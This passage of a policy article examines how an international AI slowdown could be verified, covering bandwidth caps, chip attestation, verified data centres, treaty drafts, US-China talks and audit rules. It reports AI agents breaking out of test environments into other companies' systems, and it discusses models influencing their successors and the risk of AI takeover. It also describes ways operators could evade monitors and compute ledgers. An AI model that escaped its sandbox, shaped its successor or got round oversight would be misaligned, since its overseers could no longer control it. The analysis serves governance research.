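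This tested the principle but not its security, because the monitoring software ran on the same machines it monitored. Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves call that version "trivially spoofable". A secure limit would have to be enforced by a separate device that the host cannot reprogram, and inspectors would have to look for undeclared cables and radio links.

### Training with less communication

The limit works only while training needs a lot of communication, and researchers have been reducing that need for years, mostly for legitimate reasons. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups compare results. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran it with an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic between the two machines fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still went off because each exchange produced a burst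 of at least 150 megabytes a second.

A hard limit on the link would spread those bursts out, so the delay it causes matters more than the alarm. In the example with 1 trillion weights, 500 steps take 5,000 seconds of computing and the exchange that follows takes 160,000 seconds, which makes training 32 times slower than normal instead of 16,000 times. If the groups also shorten each number from 16 bits to 4, the exchange takes 40,000 seconds and training is only eight times slower. A state with plenty of chips and patience might accept that. Inspectors could lower the limit, but not far below what customers need.

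Another answer is to limit memory as well. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design in which each group of chips, or pod, is just large enough to run the biggest model in current use. Training needs far more memory than inference, and DiLoCo assumes that each group can hold the whole model while training it. Training a model ten times larger than today's would take about 60 times the memory of a pod. Anyone cheating would have to spread each copy over dozens of pods, and those pods would need to communicate constantly. A router also sends every incoming request to a random pod, so pods cannot easily pass work to the right partner.

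Lucid, a start-up that develops verification tools, estimates that training such a model under these conditions would take at least 350 times as many chips or as much time. This figure is highly uncertain because it comes from an AI-generated analysis, and nobody had built or attacked the design when Lucid published it. According to the same analysis, the penalty could drop to about 25 times if the operator can choose which pods sit behind which router. Lucid recommends that auditors control those assignments and reshuffle them regularly.

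The design would also change how companies work, because pods could only answer requests. An AI agent that needed to search the web or run a program would have to do so through machines elsewhere. Lucid calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers. The design also would not stop anyone from using a single pod to train or post-train a model small enough to fit in it. Lucid would later add recomputation to cover those cases.

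### Inference that feeds training

An inference-only site can still help produce a forbidden model. In reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task, making the attempts is inference. The forum article *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that developers could do this part on monitored chips and calculate the changes to the weights elsewhere. Most of the computing would then take place on the monitored chips, within their limits, and restrictions on communication might do little to slow this kind of training.

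The slow link hinders the developer somewhat. After each round of changes, the developer has to send the new weights back to the monitored site so that the improved model can make the next attempts. For the model with 1 trillion weights, that again takes 44 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models through a server that the inspectors trust, so that the inspectors can confirm that each new version is permitted. A developer could still collect attempts from an approved model and use them to train another model.

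Detecting this requires somebody to look at what the model produces and where it goes, so hardware-based checks and auditors depend on each other. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on what their models write for customers, and would have auditors with broad internal access enforce the ban.

The group still considers refitting data centres for inference especially useful, because companies could keep serving customers while training stopped, which would make an agreement much less expensive to join. One drawback is that if the agreement collapsed, a country could remove the limits on its chips and suddenly have a large stock of computing power for training. For that reason, the group's *AI 2040* scenario includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

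### Chips that report on themselves

Attestation would let an inspector check a chip's software from a distance. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip and publishes a matching public key. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it is about to run and signs the hash with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The inspector then compares the hash with the approved program's hash. If the two match, the chip loaded the software its owner claimed. The inspector sees none of the owner's data during this check.

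Some chips already have such features, because companies want to protect their data from intruders. In Baker and colleagues' comparison, on-chip features give the most complete view of what a chip is used for. The AI Futures Project does not expect companies to tamper with their own machines, so it thinks attestation would suit domestic rules.

A state that owns the chip can spend as long as it likes trying to extract the key, and the check depends on that key staying secret. The supply chain is also a problem, because the Chinese government would have to trust chips that American firms designed, or the Americans would have to trust Chinese ones. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Engineers also can't fix a flaw in the silicon with an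 update, as they can with software.

Owners of existing chips can also decline to install new built-in software. For an agreement in the next year or two, taps and sensors outside the chip look more practical.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

Recomputation has to happen somewhere the company can bring its secrets without revealing them to the inspectors. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes a mutually verified data centre for this. The other half of the scheme is specialised verification hardware that gathers the evidence inside the ordinary data centres.

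Before anything secret enters such a centre, experts from both states might examine the building, the computers and the program that will run on them, then seal the equipment. The company would send in the encrypted data that the inspectors have asked about. The agreed program would then run and output only an agreed fact, such as whether all 50 sampled answers came from the approved model. Afterwards, the operators would erase the memory and check the erasure before the next test.

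The powerful chips that do the recomputation are too complicated for either side to examine fully. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes separating them from the parts that security depends on. Small, simple devices calculate the hashes, compare results and control what leaves. The powerful chips sit in an air-gapped room, which has no connection to an outside network, so a chip with a hidden flaw cannot send data out over one. The recomputation centre can be fairly small because it handles only random samples.

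Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence uses of AI. Under those conditions, they judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified if they took effect today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

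Choussat and Khoja would begin almost at once, largely because inspecting the whole lab gives up the secrecy that the Oxford scheme has to protect. A state that accepted this loss of secrecy could start sooner, but it would still lack good evidence against a partner that forged its records.

### A treaty that begins with inspectors

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans, for decades if necessary. The draft shows how checks by people and checks built into hardware might be used in sequence.

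The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Northfield's secret run, at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, was 14 times the upper limit. Any collection of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

These numbers are reasonably consistent. At the speed assumed for Northfield's chips, a group of 16 would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. One small unmonitored group therefore poses little danger, though many working together could be dangerous.

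At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant features inside the chips, which would let it permit more kinds of work with fewer inspections. Scher and colleagues consider remote attestation too immature to rely on and argue that inspectors must know where a chip is before its reports are of much use.

If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft would have the operator switch them off and inspectors keep checking that they stay off, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals. They regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort at a known site, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. On this view, states do not strictly need advanced hardware checks to stop training, but they do need them to stop it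 while leaving the chips on. With hundreds of billions of dollars invested in data centres, whether the chips can stay on could decide whether a government signs at all.

Hardware-based checks also cannot detect research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after three years a developer could stay within a limit of 10^24 FLOP and train a model as capable as one that once required 2.7 × 10^25. The draft therefore restricts this research as well. It relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work for enforcement, which is easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues believe the arrangement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they expect it to weaken as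 AI methods change.

### How ready the tools are

By mid-2026 the field had moved from designs to small prototypes. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. Its announcement gives no results from the pilot. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo has made prototypes of physical taps and of a device that limits the bandwidth of a single tray of chips.

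*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also used Amodo's sensors, to measure the electric current that an H200 draws. The recordings cover training, inference and work unrelated to AI. They include episodes of training hidden in what the operator had declared as customer service, a useful test because it resembles Northfield's trick. The test would be much harder in a crowded data centre with a government trying to disguise the signal.

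Lucid Computing is preparing a test closer to real conditions. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes racks of H100 servers inside a government-funded research institute, where the verification equipment will run alongside ordinary work. The institute's own red team, a group whose job is to break the system, sets the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and will publish failures as well as successes. This arrangement is sensible because Lucid has a commercial interest in good results. Lucid has not yet reported any results from the testbed, and it planned to have its inference-only design attacked there over the following months.

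More people are joining the work. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verifiable evidence about AI systems in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). One of the two hosts was the Center for AI Safety, where Choussat and Khoja work, so people who support starting inspections now are also helping to build the tools for later.

Estimates of the time still needed range from weeks to years, mainly because they are for different systems. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a company could install simple software monitors with a few person-weeks of work. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version of their gateway. Both estimates are for equipment that works when its host cooperates. The Oxford estimate of five years is for a system that rival states could rely on across many data centres, and it includes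 manufacturing and installation. A crash programme might shorten that, but nobody can say with confidence how well a device will resist attack until skilled attackers have spent time on it.

Even perfect devices would monitor only the sites where they are installed. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. As forbidden work comes to require fewer chips, they expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of an agreement to fail.

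The table compares auditors with broad access and hardware-based checks as of autumn 2026.

| | Auditors with broad access | Hardware-based checks |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Plans, code, conversations and the purpose of a project | Data traffic, power use, and whether sampled work matches its declaration; little about purpose |
| Whom they can withstand | A company acting alone; much less certain against a state that controls the site, staff and records | Potentially a state, but unproven; Baker and colleagues expect circumvention to remain possible until research advances |
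| What they expose | A great deal, including research methods and business plans | Little if the design works: hashes, totals and agreed answers |
| Readiness | Soon after governments grant access, using existing records | Small prototypes now; months for demonstration devices and perhaps five years for a system that rival states can rely on |
| Cost | Inspectors' salaries, staff time and lost secrets | New devices, data storage, refitted sites and a jointly checked data centre; less flexible use of chips |
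| Undeclared sites | Clues from staff and records, but no direct view | No view where nobody has installed a device; Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest point |

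## The view that a verified slowdown is out of reach or unwise

Some critics think a verified slowdown would fail or be unwise even with perfect inspectors and instruments. They argue that the American and Chinese governments will not agree to slow down, that their security services will not open strategic projects to a rival, and that a slowdown would be a mistake because it would delay the benefits of AI or give up the American lead. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For instance, a government could want a slowdown and still refuse to let foreign inspectors read its companies' code.

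### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China do talk about the risks of AI. In late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel.

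Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, the published terms don't specify whether Beijing would have to call if AI agents escaped from a Chinese company's test environment and broke into an American one.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to next exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Exchanging testing methods comes closest to verification, but it would not let either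 government check which models the other has.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

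The published accounts of the September and November meetings mention neither inspections of AI companies nor a joint slowdown. In September Trump ruled out "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that it had "some bad elements" and needed watching. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected. By the end of November the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but their dispute over chips had intensified.

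### China's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about such calls. Guo replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Many readers took this as a flat refusal. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes his reply as criticism of the calls to slow down and adds that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slower pace.

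Guo may have been responding to Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security as much as to the idea of slowing down. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that the question covered both, and it translates the same remark as a warning against "spreading threat narratives".

He gave a fuller answer the next day, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He did not offer to slow down, rule out a reciprocal limit, or mention inspectors.

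Some Chinese commentators suspect that a slowdown is another way to hold China back. Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, said in an editorial that Amodei's true aim was to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the debate in Washington as shaped by a wish to stay dominant and stop China from catching up. A treaty that bound both countries equally would partly address this objection. Chinese officials would still ask why they should accept a freeze while they are behind, especially if the American chip restrictions stayed in place.

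### Opening strategic projects to a rival

Trump gave the reason for secrecy in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He said the American lead was one to two years.

Counterintelligence officers are supposed to keep foreign agents away from the records that whole-lab inspection would open. Even the Institute for Progress, which wants to prepare for an agreement, recommends that American intelligence agencies collect information on the executives, research leads and computer systems of Chinese AI companies, and that American companies secure their models' weights against theft by states. A host that follows such advice will assume that some of the other side's inspectors work for an intelligence service. Classified military projects would be even harder to open to inspection.

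Under New START, the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors into sensitive sites to count missiles and warheads, but not to read the designs. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors read an AI company's code and messages, which is closer to reading the designs. They reply that spies already obtain much of this material. That may be true, but an official who tolerates some theft he cannot stop may still refuse to let a rival's inspectors in.

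### The case for keeping the lead

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the fullest argument for an American lead, though Anthropic was one of the companies that later endorsed the call to prepare for pacing. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying its models, and by 2028 it is 12 to 24 months ahead of China. In the other, it does neither, and China is level or only a few months behind.

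Anthropic prefers the first future partly because it expects whoever leads to shape the rules for AI, and it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most capable systems for repression and military advantage. It also argues that a close race between two countries is bad for safety, because companies feel pressure to release models before they have taken sensible precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country with a large lead has more room to be careful. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large.

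Anthropic bases its hopes for a longer lead mainly on compute. It cites a projection that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these Chinese companies and would gain from limits on them.

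These arguments weigh against slowing down alone, or signing a deal that China could break unnoticed. They are much weaker against a reciprocal slowdown that inspectors can verify, since the leader keeps roughly the same lead if both sides slow down together. *2028* does not examine that case. Amodei's own call in September for companies to slow down also suggests that someone can want both a lead and a slower pace.

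It is uncertain whether a large American lead would help negotiations. Anthropic expects it to give Washington leverage over Beijing, but Trump cited the lead as a reason not to open up. China might sign an agreement to stop the gap from growing, or it might refuse one that would make its weaker position permanent.

A slowdown would also delay whatever good the next models would have done. The Institute for Progress lists faster economic growth and new cures among the possible losses, and Trump has vowed to reject rules that would destroy the technology's "tremendous potential". How much would be lost depends heavily on the rule. A ban on new data centres would deprive people of existing models as well as future ones, whereas a limit on automated research could leave more chips for customers. People who think the danger is imaginary will see no reason to accept even a small loss, and in September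 Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a hoax".

### Both countries face the same risks

The main reply to pessimism about the American and Chinese governments is that neither can protect itself by winning the AI race. The Institute for Progress expects dangerous capabilities to spread even if the United States extends its lead, because training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year. Chinese companies would then face the same problems controlling AI as American companies, and a system that escaped in one country could do damage in the other.

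Guo's remark about loss of control shows that Chinese officials at least partly accept this. China's internet regulator updated its AI safety framework in the same week and, according to Mint, stressed the need to watch whether AI might outgrow people's ability to control it.

A shared danger does not end the prisoner's dilemma, though, because each government may still hope that the other will do the slowing.

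### Starting at home

The AI Futures Project's answer to people who think an agreement is years away is that the United States could slow its own companies first. The US government doesn't need other countries' consent to do that, and the group thinks it could order a simple pause with almost no preparation.

An obvious objection to a slowdown is that China would win the AI race. The group expects that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, longer than the current American lead of 4 to 8 months, because much Chinese progress depends on American work. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. They would have less to copy if American companies stopped advancing. The United States could speed up again if China came close.

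The group adds that American companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. If they race to build a far more capable system, China might steal it soon after they finish. The group argues that a country that slowed its research and spent the time on security could end up with a longer lead where it matters most.

These are estimates, and the American plan to speed up again depends on noticing in time that China is close. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private, which would make their progress harder to notice. The AI Futures Project also doesn't claim that a national slowdown would make AI safe. In an example with made-up but deliberately chosen numbers, the chance that AI systems irreversibly take over is 75% in a full-speed race and about 40% under American regulation that still keeps the country ahead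 of China.

The group's members also disagree about when to begin. All of them would slow down sharply once AI can do the work of a company's software engineers, and their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting now would clearly be good, while others expect little or no benefit. They agree on a moderate trial now, such as requiring companies to use 5–20% of their compute for safety research.

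### Preparing without committing

The Institute for Progress does not think the evidence yet justifies a slowdown, but it wants the United States to be able to verify one if that changes. It warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or switch data centres off.

Its report makes 23 recommendations, including a consortium of government and industry to develop verification tools. The consortium would be led jointly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. It would build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It would also run a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that a rival had broken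 one. The contest would provide some of the evidence about determined cheating that the case for inspectors lacks.

IFP would also use the new dialogue with China to draft shared guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to discuss which verification tools each side would accept. Neither government would have to promise to slow down.

IFP also wants to extend the American lead, which it puts at about eight months, to more than two years if everything goes well. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against distillation. This could win over people who fear falling behind, and it would give the United States more time to manage risks. But the plan would ask Chinese officials to help design verification while Washington tried to cut off their supply of chips. The objections to November's restrictions suggest how they might respond.

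### Which events would change the picture

Friendly summits are weak evidence that the governments would accept limits. A written list of incidents that each side must report, with a deadline, would be modest evidence against the pessimists. A joint statement accepting any limit on AI research would be much stronger evidence. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet before their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. The pessimists' case will be stronger if the talks continue but produce only general phrases, or if one government learns of a serious incident from the newspapers.

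A reciprocal visit to one ordinary commercial data centre would be a low-risk test of the claim about security services. If the two countries could not arrange even that, a proposal to let inspectors read company messages would be unlikely to succeed. A successful visit would still provide little evidence about military projects.

American politics could also shift. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause on advanced AI, but that is not her party's policy, and a law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If Congress did slow American companies, China's response would be the best available test of the fear that the United States would lose its lead. Chinese developers might slow down too, or they might catch up in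 six months instead of a year.

Choussat and Khoja expect a serious shock to create the political will that is now missing. The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents were a small test of that idea. Within about two months, the governments had agreed on an incident channel but not on a slower pace. If a much more damaging incident also led only to talks, it would be hard to keep believing that a crisis will make the two sides accept inspectors.

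## Can auditors tell permitted work from forbidden work?

A job record at an AI company shows how many chips a job used, for how long, and what code it ran. Whether the job was allowed depends on the rule. Under a full pause, an auditor who finds code that adjusts a model's weights needs little more evidence to establish a breach. Under a limit on automated research, a job selected by a person can be allowed while a job with identical code selected by a model is forbidden.

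The table covers the main rules that the AI Futures Project and Choussat and Khoja discuss.

| Rule | Records an auditor would use | Judgement left over |
|---|---|---|
| Full training pause | Job lists, power use, code that updates weights, customer bills | Whether a paid service that adapts a model for a customer counts as training |
| At least 70% of compute for outside customers | Chip-hours by purpose, request counts, contracts, payments | Whether the customers are independent and their requests genuine |
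| At least 25% for published safety research | Job lists, compared with published code and results | Which details the company may withhold |
| No models under nine months old in AI research | Training dates, logs of which model answered which request | Whether a request counts as help with AI research |
| Limits on post-training | Training data, practice tasks, test scores before and after | How large a gain is too large |
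| Limits on automated research | Agent logs, approvals, chip-hours spent on internal inference | Whether a human really directed the work |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | All of the above, plus safety tests, incident reports and interviews | Almost everything |

A pause is the easiest rule to audit. If companies may use chips only to serve outside customers, every other chip has to stand idle, and an auditor can ask which customer any busy machine is serving. Some jobs would still be hard to classify. AI companies sell fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights using a customer's own examples, and a big enough fine-tuning job is a training run even though a customer is paying for it. A pause with an exception for safety research would be much harder to audit, because somebody would have to decide which training was for safety.

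Under limits on the size of training runs, such as those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, auditors mostly don't need to judge what a run is for. These limits don't help with research, because auditors can infer little about a research job's purpose from its size.

### The compute ledger

A rule about shares of compute turns much of the audit into bookkeeping. A month has about 730 hours, so a company with 1 million Nvidia H100 chips has about 730 million chip-hours to account for. Under the AI Futures Project's example, at least 511 million go to outside customers and 182.5 million to published safety research. That leaves at most 5%, or 36.5 million, for making models more capable.

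Suppose the company mislabels 2% of its chip-hours. Capability research gains 14.6 million chip-hours, which raises its share by 40%. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, the mislabelled chip-hours come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That takes only 20,000 of the company's million chips, running all month. Frontier training runs have grown since GPT-4, but better algorithms get far more out of the same number of operations.

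An auditor would first check that the ledger's entries, including those for idle and broken machines, add up to the number of installed chips multiplied by the hours in the month. The auditor would then check individual entries. For outside customers, the auditor can estimate the chip-hours needed from the number of requests and compare the estimate with the ledger.

That estimate will be rough, because the chip time a request takes depends on its length, how many requests the chips handle together, and how much of an earlier answer the company can reuse. If the auditor's estimate is accurate to within 5%, the figure of 511 million chip-hours could be off by about 25 million. That is more than the company stole, and 70% of its whole research allowance. A quota that leaves a small remainder for research is therefore hard to check by looking at the large categories alone. The auditor also has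 to open individual jobs and see what they did.

The damage from a 2% fraud depends on how the company uses the extra chip-hours. If it spreads them over many experiments, a 40% larger budget will probably speed up research by less than 40%, because each step in capability multiplies the compute needed. If it puts them all into one forbidden training run, it may gain a model the agreement was supposed to prevent.

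### Safety research and capability research

The 25% share for safety research is harder to audit because the same experiment often advances both safety and capabilities. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer makes it safer and more useful to customers. Research on why agents drift away from their instructions during long tasks may produce agents that can finish longer tasks. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and points out that the company will know much more about an experiment than the regulator does.

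Its solution is to require the company to publish the code and results of everything it runs on the safety share. Auditors could then compare a list of jobs with a list of publications, without having to judge the purpose of each job. This relies on the company's self-interest. If it used a million of these chip-hours to develop a better training method, its competitors would get the method without using any of their own chip-hours to develop it. The company would do better to keep such work inside its 5%.

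Publishing everything could make the safety research worse. Researchers want to experiment with the company's best models and its real code, and the company won't let them if the code then becomes public. The group would exempt some material in advance, such as code that reveals how a model is built, and let researchers appeal to the auditors for more exemptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the company still published any gains in capability. In deciding appeals, they would still have to make some of the judgements that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

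The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute, which would do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement works. It also considers a competing design in which auditors do judge whether work is safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's main models.

A company could obey the publication rule and still benefit, because it learns the results before anyone else and may be the only company with the private code needed to exploit them. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% safety share advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. This raises the effective research share from 5% to 10%, so the 2% fraud increases it by 20% instead of 40%.

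A 25% minimum would also be a large change from current practice. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research and development (R&D) compute to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. For research driven by AI systems, the share was about 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls these figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. The proposed 25% would apply to all of a company's compute, including the chips that serve customers, so the gap is wider than these percentages suggest. A company that has to multiply its safety work quickly will be tempted to relabel other research as safety work.

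### Data that comes back from customers

Chip-hours sold to customers can also improve the company's own models. Suppose a contractor buys inference from the company, has the model attempt a million programming tasks, grades the attempts, and sells the best 100,000 back as training data. The company correctly records the chip-hours as inference for an outside customer, and the contractor has paid for them, but the company has done a large part of a post-training run outside its research allowance.

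To enforce the AI Futures Project's ban on such data, auditors would need purchase contracts and a record of where each training data set came from. They could also search the stored answers to customers for passages from the training data, but this would fail if a contractor had rewritten the answers. Auditors could also open ordinary customer accounts under false names and enter rare invented phrases. If those phrases later turn up in a training set, the company has trained on customer data.

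Some cases would remain unclear. Customers post the model's answers on public websites, where the company collects text for pre-training. A data supplier may say that people wrote its examples when a model wrote most of them. An auditor can insist on records and visit the supplier, but eventually has to decide how much checking is enough.

### Which model helped, and who was in charge

To check a ban on using new models for AI research, auditors could start with company records of when each model finished training and inference logs showing which model answered each request. The AI Futures Project likes this rule because it would delay the point at which a highly capable model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. The public would also probably get to use each model before it helped build the next one.

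METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much a company would lose under the rule. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Under a nine-month rule, its researchers could not have used the first of them until April 2027, or the last until June or July. In informal polls, staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers those answers very weak evidence, but staff who believe them will be reluctant to give up the model.

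Auditors would have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. Using the newest model to repair a billing page presumably doesn't count, but using it to repair the software that feeds data to every training run probably does. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to draw this line with practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, unless they made the rule too complicated or too easy to get around. Testing is a difficult case because a company that tests a new model on realistic research problems may get usable research out of the test. The clock would also have to restart whenever the company trained an old model further.

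To check a limit on automated research, auditors would have to judge how much people are involved in the work. Anthropic rates its own research on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

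An agreement could forbid work at AL4 and above. Auditors would then have to distinguish close direction from supervision, and a company could make this harder by having an engineer approve every step. Logs would help somewhat by showing how long each approval took. Few auditors would call it close direction if one engineer approved 300 plans in a day and spent eight seconds on each, but they might disagree with each other if the engineer approved 30 plans and spent five minutes on each.

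A ban on fully autonomous research alone would be easier to define but would have done little to slow Anthropic in 2026. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, though it stresses how uncertain that is. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. A rule covering most of the speed-up would therefore also have to cover AI assistance, which means nearly everything the researchers do at a computer.

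To verify limits on post-training, Choussat and Khoja propose that inspectors check which skills the training data target and how much more capable and efficient the model is afterwards. Inspectors could permit training for safety or for narrow scientific uses such as medicine, and block the deployment of a model whose general abilities had jumped. They would not have to ask what the researchers intended, but the two states would still have to agree on how large a gain is acceptable and which tests should measure it.

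Training a model in a permitted skill can also improve its forbidden ones. Choussat and Khoja would allow training on formally verified code, which comes with a mathematical proof that it does what it should. A model that gets better at writing such code may well get better at programming in general, one of the main skills needed for automated AI research. Auditors would therefore have to test for gains well outside the permitted subject.

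### A ceiling on risk

Under the AI Futures Project's preferred rule, the government would average several outside assessors' estimates of the chance of an irreversible AI takeover and require each company to stay below a limit, such as about 1% per month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%, since 1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42. The group calls the 1% limit enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

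A limit on estimated takeover risk would let companies earn permission to move faster by being safer. A company that caught a model trying to influence its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model, whereas a quota would only slow the company down. But no AI takeover has ever happened, so assessors have no record against which to check an estimate of 1%.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a current example of such judgements. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

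The next review was more favorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and it could not say with confidence whether they had, even with access to the private version of the report.

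The problem would be worse between rival states. A Chinese assessor has a reason to rate American companies as dangerous, and an American assessor has a reason to do the same to Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project already worries that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, because nobody can prove that the assessor's judgement was biased. It is much easier to show that a count of chip-hours is wrong.

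### Finding the few jobs that matter

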